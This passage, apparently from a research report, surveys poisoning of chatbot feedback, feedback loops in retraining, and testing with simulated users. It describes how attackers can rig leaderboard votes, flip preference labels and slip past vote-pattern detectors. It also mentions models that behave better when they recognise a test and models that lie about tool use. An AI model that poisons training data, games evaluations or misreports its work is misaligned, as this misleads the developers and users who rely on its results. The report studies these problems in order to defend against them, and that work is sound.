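The Chatbot Arena study estimated that, without defences, an attacker could change a model's rank with roughly a thousand votes. The main expense would be about $440 for software that recognises which model wrote a reply. The researchers tested this only in simulation, and the site's operators knew of no real attempts. The site already had some protection against bots, and the operators were adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated accounts.

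The researchers also designed a statistical check on voting patterns. It estimates how likely an honest user would be to cast the same votes as a given account, and flags the account if that likelihood is too low. The check caught attackers who promoted one model and voted at random on the others. Attackers who followed the public ranking in their other votes evaded it. The site could catch them by adding random errors to its published ranking, which their votes would then copy, but honest visitors would get a less accurate ranking.

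Such checks inevitably flag some honest people. The researchers used a threshold of 1%, which in a community of 100,000 honest users would mean about 1,000 false alarms. People with unusual tastes are the most likely to be flagged, although a company may learn most from their ratings. Logins have a drawback too, because people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may decide not to rate the answer.

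Even a perfect identity check would not guarantee sincere feedback, since a rich attacker can hire real people. Attackers can also steer the feedback from genuine accounts without their owners' knowledge. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) shows that planted posts can influence what an AI agent likes when it runs someone's social media account.

### Screening the conversations behind the ratings

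A company can also check whether a rated reply repeats what the user wrote. In the MIT attack, the false statement appeared in the attacker's prompt before it appeared in the reply. A filter could discard or give less weight to ratings of replies that mostly repeat the user's words. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a filter, and attackers would try to disguise their prompts. The filter would also discard honest ratings from people who ask a chatbot to proofread a letter or choose between two slogans.

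Screening that relies only on a score for the reply may catch very little poisoned feedback. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned preferences for image generators, detectors that used reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 5% of the clean ones. If a text filter performed equally well on the 2,000 items in the earlier example, it would remove about 17 of the 200 poisoned items and 90 of the 1,800 honest ones, lowering the poisoned share only from 10% to 9.7%.

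A company might instead ask another AI model whether each piece of feedback is right. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared replies that models had revised with and without seeing the user's feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the user's problem much more often, but when a fix depended entirely on the feedback, AI judges frequently preferred the worse reply. A filter that kept only the feedback an AI judge agreed with could therefore discard corrections the company could not get elsewhere.

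### Training methods that limit outliers

Robust averaging reduces the effect of unusual contributions during training. Suppose the feedback from five groups of users would change one of the model's parameters by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0. The last group pulls the ordinary average up to 1.8. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is about 1.03.

Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, tested attacks on search engines that learn from clicks. Ten simulated participants each trained a copy of the ranking model on their own users' clicks and sent the result to a central server. The attackers clicked on irrelevant search results. When honest users clicked somewhat carelessly, attackers who controlled 20% of the participants could do significant damage.

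The researchers compared the median, the trimmed mean and two versions of Krum, a method that selects the contributions closest to the others. Krum usually helped once attackers controlled at least 20% of the participants, but at 10%, the share in the MIT experiments, all four methods gave little protection. Krum and the median also made search results worse when there was no attack, because they left out some honest contributions. If the group that suggested 5.0 were a hospital with unusual patients, robust averaging would exclude what it had learned. The experiment had only ten participants, so a chatbot company with millions of users would first have to decide how to group them.

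Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, adapted the idea to DPO. Their attacker reverses some of the preferences in the training data, so that the worse reply counts as the better one. For each pair of replies, they calculate how much a reversal could affect training:

s = β × ‖ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)‖

Here ψ turns a question x and a reply y into a list of numbers, the double bars denote the distance between two lists, and β is a training setting. The score is the same whichever reply is marked as better, so a company can calculate it without knowing which preferences are false. The company then removes the K pairs with the highest scores or gives them less weight.

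In the main test, the attacker reversed 30% of 160,000 preferences, which the researchers call a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker chose the highest-scoring pairs, removing them reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker aimed for a particular change in the model, the distance was 0.118 with the best version of the method, compared with 0.130 for a similar method without trimming. The company also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the company discards more honest data than necessary. When the attack was small, losing that data could do more harm than the attack. The theory and main tests cover only a simple type of model.

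*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) proves that when online shops rank products by clicks, a small number of early fake clicks can permanently distort the rankings that standard algorithms produce. If fake clicks push a worse product to the top and real customers don't look below it, the better product never gets the clicks that would correct the ranking.

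One of their algorithms requires extra evidence before ranking one product above another, in proportion to the expected number of fake users. Another handles an unknown number of fake users by learning at several speeds in parallel. The slower levels use fewer customers' clicks, so they receive fewer fake clicks, and they pass their more reliable conclusions to the faster levels. Both eventually find the right ranking, but the extra caution means that a good new product may take longer to rise.

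### Testing an update on facts that attackers might change

Some poisoned feedback will get through, so the company also needs to test the updated model before release. Bursztein recommends running the old and new models on the same traffic to see what changed, and keeping a set of examples that every new model must get right. The MIT attack barely changed the general score, so that set needs coding tasks with known security risks and questions about specific facts held out from the training data. The questions should include both multiple-choice and open-ended ones, because the attack often affected only one kind of answer.

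No fixed set of tests can cover every fact that somebody might want to change. Suppose a batch of feedback covers 10,000 subjects and an attacker has poisoned one. If the company tests 500 subjects at random, it has a 5% chance of testing the poisoned one. It would do better to start with subjects where a few accounts, or many new ones, supplied most of the ratings. Limiting how much each update can change the model could reduce the damage from anything the tests miss.

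These tests can also block honest corrections. If users have taught the model the name of a new prime minister, an outdated test will mark the right answer wrong. Before rejecting an update, someone should check each changed answer against a reliable source and look at the ratings that led to the change.

If the change does come from an attack, the company will want to remove the attacker's influence without losing everyone else's feedback. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) proposes a way to do this for search engines, using stored copies of each participant's past updates. A chatbot company that wants the same option has to record which account supplied each rating before training on the ratings, and keep those records secure, because they link people to their private conversations.

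## Working out the effect of retraining on data the system has influenced

Honest feedback can still mislead the company that trains on it, because the previous version of the model helped to produce that feedback. For example, people watch the videos a site puts at the top of the page, and the site then learns from what they watched. With a few assumptions about how strongly people respond to the model's output, designers can calculate whether repeated retraining will make the model settle, swing back and forth, or magnify the first version's mistakes.

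### Why the stable model may not be the best one

The distribution map D(θ), the data that arise once people respond to a model with parameters θ, comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*. They studied a company that releases a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to them, and repeats:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data its release produces returns the same model. The best model is the one with the lowest average error on the data its own release produces. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model and the best model can differ, and the same arithmetic works for a video site.

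Suppose viewers would finish 70% of comedies and 30% of lectures if the site treated both alike. The site gives better places to videos it expects people to finish, so the true rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points it is below. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% for comedies, and its release raises the true rate to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, and the one after that predicts 74.8%. The predictions eventually settle at 75% for comedies and 25% for lectures.

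| Model | Prediction for comedies | Share actually finished | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The best model is best only in the sense that it has the lowest prediction error after release. It exaggerates, but its predictions push viewers closer to always finishing comedies and never finishing lectures, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company that aims for the lowest error after release may be favouring models that change people's behaviour.

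A company can test whether a model is stable by refitting it to current data and seeing whether it changes. It can't as easily test whether the model is the best one, because it has no data on how people would respond to the alternatives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

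ε < γ/L

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance that the points in one would have to move to match the other. The other two quantities describe the loss, the error that training minimises. Its curvature γ is how steeply it rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and its smoothness L limits how much its slope changes when a data point changes. Retraining settles if people's response to changes in the model is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the parameters.

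The condition follows in three steps. Two models a distance d apart produce data at most εd apart. This difference in data changes the slope of the loss by at most Lεd. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most Lεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εL/γ, and the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1. Ten rounds bring a model about 1,000 times closer to the stable one if the factor is 0.5, but may leave about a third of the distance if it is 0.9.

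If people respond too abruptly, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app forecasts traffic on a side road from 0 (clear) to 1 (jammed). Drivers all avoid the road if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of 1 leaves the road clear, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which causes a jam, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern as a counterexample. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1954 result by the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who showed that if outcomes change continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published, though retraining isn't guaranteed to find it.

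The condition is a worst-case guarantee, so retraining can settle even when the condition isn't met. It also requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which some simple models have but the large neural networks behind chatbots do not. A chatbot company therefore can't calculate γ/L to find a safe level of influence.

The theory is relevant to how often to release a new version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing after every small update with collecting more data from each version first. Frequent releases work well when the model has little influence on the data, but collecting more data first converges faster when its influence is strong. Cursor's five-hour cycle is closer to collecting more data first, since it gathers a large batch from each version.

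### Hardt's model of strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers models whose influence may be larger than everything else in the data. He uses the example of a site that predicts how long people will watch each video. If fₜ is the prediction of version t, the average watch time after its release is

αf∗ + βfₜ

The stable signal f∗ is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the viewing due to the video's quality, and α is its strength. The second term is the model's own influence. If β is 0.5, each extra minute of predicted watch time leads the site to show the video more prominently, which adds half a minute of actual viewing.

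The next version minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions. For a candidate prediction a and an average outcome m, this means minimising

(a − m)² + δa²

where δ is the strength of the penalty. The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the average outcome for m gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf∗ + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

Set f∗ and α to 1 and start from a prediction of 0:

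| Round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.156 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.2 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 113 | 1.89 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

In the middle column, every extra minute of prediction adds a minute and a half of viewing, so predictions grow without limit. (In reality they would stop when viewers ran out of time.) The penalty makes the same cycle settle. In general, retraining settles if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the limit is

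αf∗/(1 + δ − β)

When β is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome. With β at −0.5 and no penalty, successive predictions start at 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and approach two thirds while alternating above and below it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and prevents some readmissions by following up with them. Its example of the opposite case, a positive β, is a prediction of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

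### Why the ranking survives but the size does not

Both limits in the table are twice the stable signal, but only one is accurate. With β at 0.5, a prediction of 2 minutes leads to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 minutes of viewing, so it is correct. With β at 1.5 and the penalty, a prediction of 2 minutes leads to 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes, so the model permanently predicts half the actual viewing time. The penalty stops the growth by making the predictions too small. Such a model could still rank videos, but the site shouldn't use its figures to sell advertising by the minute.

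The ranking survives because retraining adds the same αf∗ every round, while the influence of the first model fades. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by β/(1 + δ), which is 0.75 in the last column. Suppose two videos have qualities of 1 and 3, and the first model wrongly predicts 5 minutes for the worse one and 0 for the better one. With the penalty, the predictions approach 2 and 6, and the better video is ahead by round 3, at 3.5 to 3.3. Without it, the worse video is still ahead in round 3, at 21.6 to 14.3, and it stays ahead forever because the first model's mistake grows faster than retraining can correct it.

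If the outcomes contain no stable signal, α is zero and the formula becomes

fₜ₊₁ = βfₜ/(1 + δ)

The predictions then shrink to zero if β is smaller than 1 + δ, stay where they started if it is equal, and grow if it is larger. (A negative β also makes them change sign every round.) The model learns nothing about the videos from retraining in any of these cases. If viewers watch whatever is at the top, the ranking only reflects which videos the first model happened to rank highest.

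Hardt shows that a site can handle even stronger positive influence by rescaling its predictions after every round, so that only their proportions matter. In his example, clicks depend 90% on the site's display ranking and 10% on quality. His bound implies that a model whose predictions start out unrelated to quality, at an angle of 90 degrees to it, needs at most 24 rounds to come within 10 degrees. Those 24 rounds take five days if the site retrains every five hours, or six years if it retrains with each quarterly release.

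These results assume that β, the model's influence, is the same for every item. If β varies between items, the ranking can change too. A video with a signal of 1 and a β of 0.8 ends up at 1/0.2 = 5, while a better one with a signal of 1.2 and a β of 0.5 ends up at 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. A video that gains more from a good position can therefore stay ranked above a better one indefinitely.

The stable signal also may not be what the designer wants. If users rate flattering replies higher no matter which model wrote them, that preference is part of f∗, and retraining moves the model towards it. The signal itself may change over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies models that train on the outputs users select, while those outputs gradually change what users prefer.

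### Estimating how strongly a model influences its data

In Hardt's model, three consecutive versions are enough to work out β. In the last column of the table, the first three predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.875, so the changes are 0.5 and 0.375. Their ratio is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. A company could do this long before the predictions settle.

The method fails if people's tastes change between releases for other reasons, because the ratio then reflects both causes. Sampling error is a further problem. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an error in one version affects the data for the next, so a margin of error based only on the latest data can be too narrow. In the paper's experiments, such margins failed to include the stable model far more often than they should have. One experiment used a system that assigns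 questions to language models and learns from the answers it collects.

A site could measure the signal more directly by showing a small, random share of visitors an order that ignores the predictions. Their watch times would contain αf∗ without the model's influence on the order, though these visitors would see a worse selection.

Hardt applies similar arithmetic to a language model that trains partly on its own output. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the previous version and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the model's difference from human text by λ. With 10% fresh text, 35% of the difference remains after ten rounds. If the company instead adds each batch to a growing pool, the difference shrinks more slowly, and about 81% remains after ten rounds when the initial pool is the size of one batch.

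Under the formula, retraining with no fresh text leaves the model unchanged. This result assumes unlimited data. In practice, a model trained repeatedly on finite samples of generated text can lose rare material, which researchers call model collapse. Human text is also no longer fully independent of the models, since many people now write with help from them.

### When the data cover only the places where the system acted

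Hardt's formulas assume that every kind of input keeps appearing in the data with its outcome. This assumption fails for systems that record outcomes only for the options they chose, such as a news site that logs clicks on the articles it shows.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. In its simplest model, a city has one officer and two areas. Coloured balls in an urn represent the records, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the software draws a ball to choose where to send the officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour.

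When crime is equally common in both areas, retraining does not move the patrols towards an even split. The long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on the initial number of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B should receive about 52% of patrols, but in the long run the software sends the officer to B every day.

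However, this process can take an extremely long time. In this urn, the number of B records grows roughly as the number of A records to the power 1.1. If each area starts with 100 records, B receives 90% of patrols only after the officer has recorded more than three trillion crimes. For areas this similar, the more realistic danger is that the initial records determine the patrols for decades. Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

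Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most records had 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the software moved towards sending all patrols to the first area.

Crime reports from residents reduce the problem, because residents can report crimes no matter where police patrol. When reported crimes count as much as those officers discover, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, much closer to 56.7%. But this assumes that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate.

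### Correcting for where the system looked

The remedy is to discard more records from the areas that police visit more. If the software sends the officer to an area 90% of the time, it drops 90% of the crimes discovered there. Here is the calculation for 1,000 days, with crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
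| Share of records dropped | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9.9 |

In the raw records, A appears to have about eight times as much crime as B. After some records are dropped, the rest have the correct ratio of 10 to 11. Dropping records wastes data, so a department could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B.

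The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a police department could use it with a product whose code it can't alter. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system. Without the correction, the predicted shares varied widely between runs and did not converge to the right values. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right values. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. If they record minor offences more readily in one area, the corrected data will still contain that bias.

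Other products can use the same correction if they record the probability of each action when they take it. A news site that showed an article to 5% of similar readers can give each of those readers' clicks a weight of 20. The method fails for options the site never shows, because there is no data on them to weight.

### When a bank never sees what rejected applicants would have done

Many lenders accept every applicant above a cut-off score and reject everyone else, so they never learn whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a bank that retrains only on accepted applicants can end up arbitrarily far from the stable model. This can happen even if the model does not influence how people behave.

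In the proof, 90% of applicants belong to one group, 10% belong to another, and everyone would repay. The bank's model is deliberately crude, with a single parameter θ that cannot be negative. Raising θ raises the small group's scores and lowers the large group's. With complete data, the best value is zero, which treats both groups alike and accepts everyone. But if the bank starts with any value above zero, it accepts only the small group. All of them repay, so retraining raises θ to the highest value allowed. The bank keeps rejecting the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid, and its data contain only loans that were repaid.

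Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on a cautious estimate for rejected applicants. The bank sets a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, based on similar applicants it accepted in the past. For example, if an accepted applicant had a 70% chance of repaying, and the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference between applicants, then a rejected applicant one unit away has a chance of between 55% and 85%. The bank trains on real outcomes for the applicants it accepted and on an estimate close to the worst case within those limits for the applicants it rejected.

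They prove that this keeps the model within a certain distance of the stable one, and that tighter limits reduce this distance. They tested the method in a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method came closer to the model trained on complete data than any alternative they tried. A method that reused data from earlier versions did almost no better than training only on the latest accepted applicants.

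The main weakness is that the simulation treated the figure of 15 points as known. A bank that uses a strict cut-off can't work out this figure from accepted applicants alone. The bank could estimate it by accepting a few low-scoring applicants at random, as the researchers did in a further experiment. Some of those loans would fail, so the bank has to weigh their cost against continuing to reject people who would have repaid.

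### When different groups train different models

Users also affect the data by choosing which system to use. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examine what happens if people with different politics choose different chatbots and each chatbot learns from its own users. They draw on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

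To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on 500 political survey questions. One copy learned from simulated users of whom 90% were Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse mix. They then asked both copies 160 questions that had not been in the training data and on which the parties' answers differed widely. The results are averages over five runs:

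| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |

In every run, the copy trained mostly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs for a given model would lean this way only about 3% of the time. The effect also spread to new subjects. When the researchers removed a whole policy area from Qwen's training, its two copies still disagreed on about 34% to 40% of the questions in that area, depending on the prompt's wording. The political direction carried over less consistently in the other two models.

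The feedback was synthetic and the sorting deliberately extreme, so the figures aren't estimates of how far apart commercial chatbots are moving. Simulated users from the same party also always agreed. If 55% of Democrats in the survey chose one answer and 45% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. The results also depended heavily on the strength of training. With a gentler setting, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions and those of Mistral on 3.8%.

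The researchers also simulated a market of 5,000 users and four chatbots. Users chose chatbots close to their own politics, and each chatbot moved towards its users' views while a penalty pulled it back to the centre. Small initial differences often grew, but only when users cared enough about political fit and the chatbots adapted strongly enough to overcome the penalty. The chatbots' final positions had a correlation of 0.974 with their initial ones. This resembles Hardt's model without a stable signal, because the feedback each chatbot receives depends on where it started. Nobody has yet tested whether real users would notice the differences that training produced and switch chatbots because of them.

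### What pooling feedback can and cannot fix

Törnberg and colleagues also tested pooling, which means training both copies on feedback from the whole population. They used a smaller version of Qwen, with 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced more and more of each copy's own feedback:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
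| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

At 100%, both copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% roughly shows how much they would differ by chance. The researchers ran each condition only once, with one small model, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the steady fall supports their explanation that the copies moved apart because their feedback came from different people.

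Pooling is easy for a company that runs several versions of one model, but it doesn't settle whose preferences the shared model should follow. If one group supplies 80% of the ratings, a simple pool mostly reflects that group. The company could give each group equal weight, but it would need to know its users' politics, which many people would rather not disclose. Pooling also removes differences that users need, such as those between a hospital's assistant and a school's. It doesn't address users sorting themselves between companies unless rivals cooperate, for example by using shared reference data.

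A model trained on pooled feedback can also learn to answer each group differently. In another single-run experiment, the researchers trained each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with every example labelled by the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, compared with 3% to 4% for Qwen. Mistral had diverged least when its copies learned from separate audiences, so little divergence in that test may not mean that a model will give both parties the same answers after training on pooled feedback.

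## Testing before release under realistic conditions of use

A model that scores well on held-out data can fail when the inputs change. It can also fail when users bring the same problems as the test set, because they describe those problems differently and have to act on the replies themselves.

### Why people did worse than the models they consulted

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

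The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations.

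| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as those with a chatbot, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

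Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, 16 users left out necessary details in their first message, and only 7 of those added more later. Users then had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

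Small differences in wording also changed the models' advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the usual tests, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none.

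If simulated patients were accurate stand-ins for real people, real people would score about 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For choosing a course of action, real people scored only 2 to 3.3 points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores had no relationship.

### Whether better models or better design would close the gap

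The participants were imagining an illness and used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. One of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

Even a more capable model cannot use a symptom that the user never mentions, but follow-up questions can elicit it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a well-formed test question and what a patient provides. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.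 A test that supplies the full history can't show whether a model would have elicited it.

A Google study suggests that the design of the conversation matters. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 American adults use a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used an agent that followed a structured workflow, and others used a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. The structured agent did better in both clinicians' blind ratings and participants' own reports. Both groups used AI, so the study does not show whether either chatbot was better than none.

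The clinicians' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings. A team that asked only one group would learn little about what the other thought.

### Simulated users as stand-ins for real ones

Recruiting hundreds of people to test every new version is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps customers with flights and online orders. The study gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated users, all working with the same agent.

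The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more polite, supplied more details at once and showed less frustration when something went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when playing a customer. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

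People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring, which checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successful. Replacing simulated users with real ones therefore fixes only part of the test if the scoring stays the same.

Simulated users can also make a product look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected τ-bench shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance may explain part of the first difference, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

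The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Tests with simulated users also predicted the agent's results less accurately for AAVE speakers. A team that tested only with simulated users could overlook the people its product serves worst.

Some simulators also get people's reactions wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared each user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat with a simulated one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their view and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. The main simulator, based on a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1% of each. It objected mostly when the chatbot's position was wrong, even if that meant disputing the simulated user's own opinion.

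Such a simulator would be a poor choice for a sycophancy test, which needs a user who sticks to a mistaken belief when the model is right. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came closer to real users, so a team has to check the simulator it plans to use. Language models labelled the messages in this study, and the result varied somewhat depending on which model did the labelling.

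In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) took 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and, at several points in each, had a simulated customer write the next message in place of the real one. The simulator imitated eventual buyers well. Real customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, but their simulated versions did so in only 13.5%. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A company that relied on the simulation would overestimate how well pushy selling works. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest did not solve the problem, because its versions of the eventual buyers then became too reluctant.

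Other results are more favourable to simulated users. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators given a profile of a user's background and writing style rated AI assistants on maths tutoring and document writing. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. That may be enough to discard clearly weak versions, but it does not show how often a product will fail. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies assistants trained on simulated users. Testing these assistants on simulators they had not trained with exposed the same weaknesses as testing with real people.

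Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many versions of a system, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A team using this method needs to keep some human conversations out of the data it uses to improve the simulator, or it will have no independent data to check the simulator against.

### How OpenAI tests a new model on old conversations

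A company that already has a product can use what its users really wrote. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described a method called deployment simulation. The full paper, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divides it into five steps:

1. OpenAI samples recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
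2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model, with fixed grading instructions, counts each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real conversations, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

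If the grader flags 40 of 200,000 regenerated replies for claiming work that the model has not done, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

With this method, designers don't have to guess what users will ask. The new model is also less likely to classify the conversation as a test, which matters if it behaves better in tests it recognizes. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests.

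### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about tool use. The data came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for the excluded conversations.

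Deployment simulation was compared with an older OpenAI test, which covers nine of the categories and uses real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate in one of these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older test in 7.

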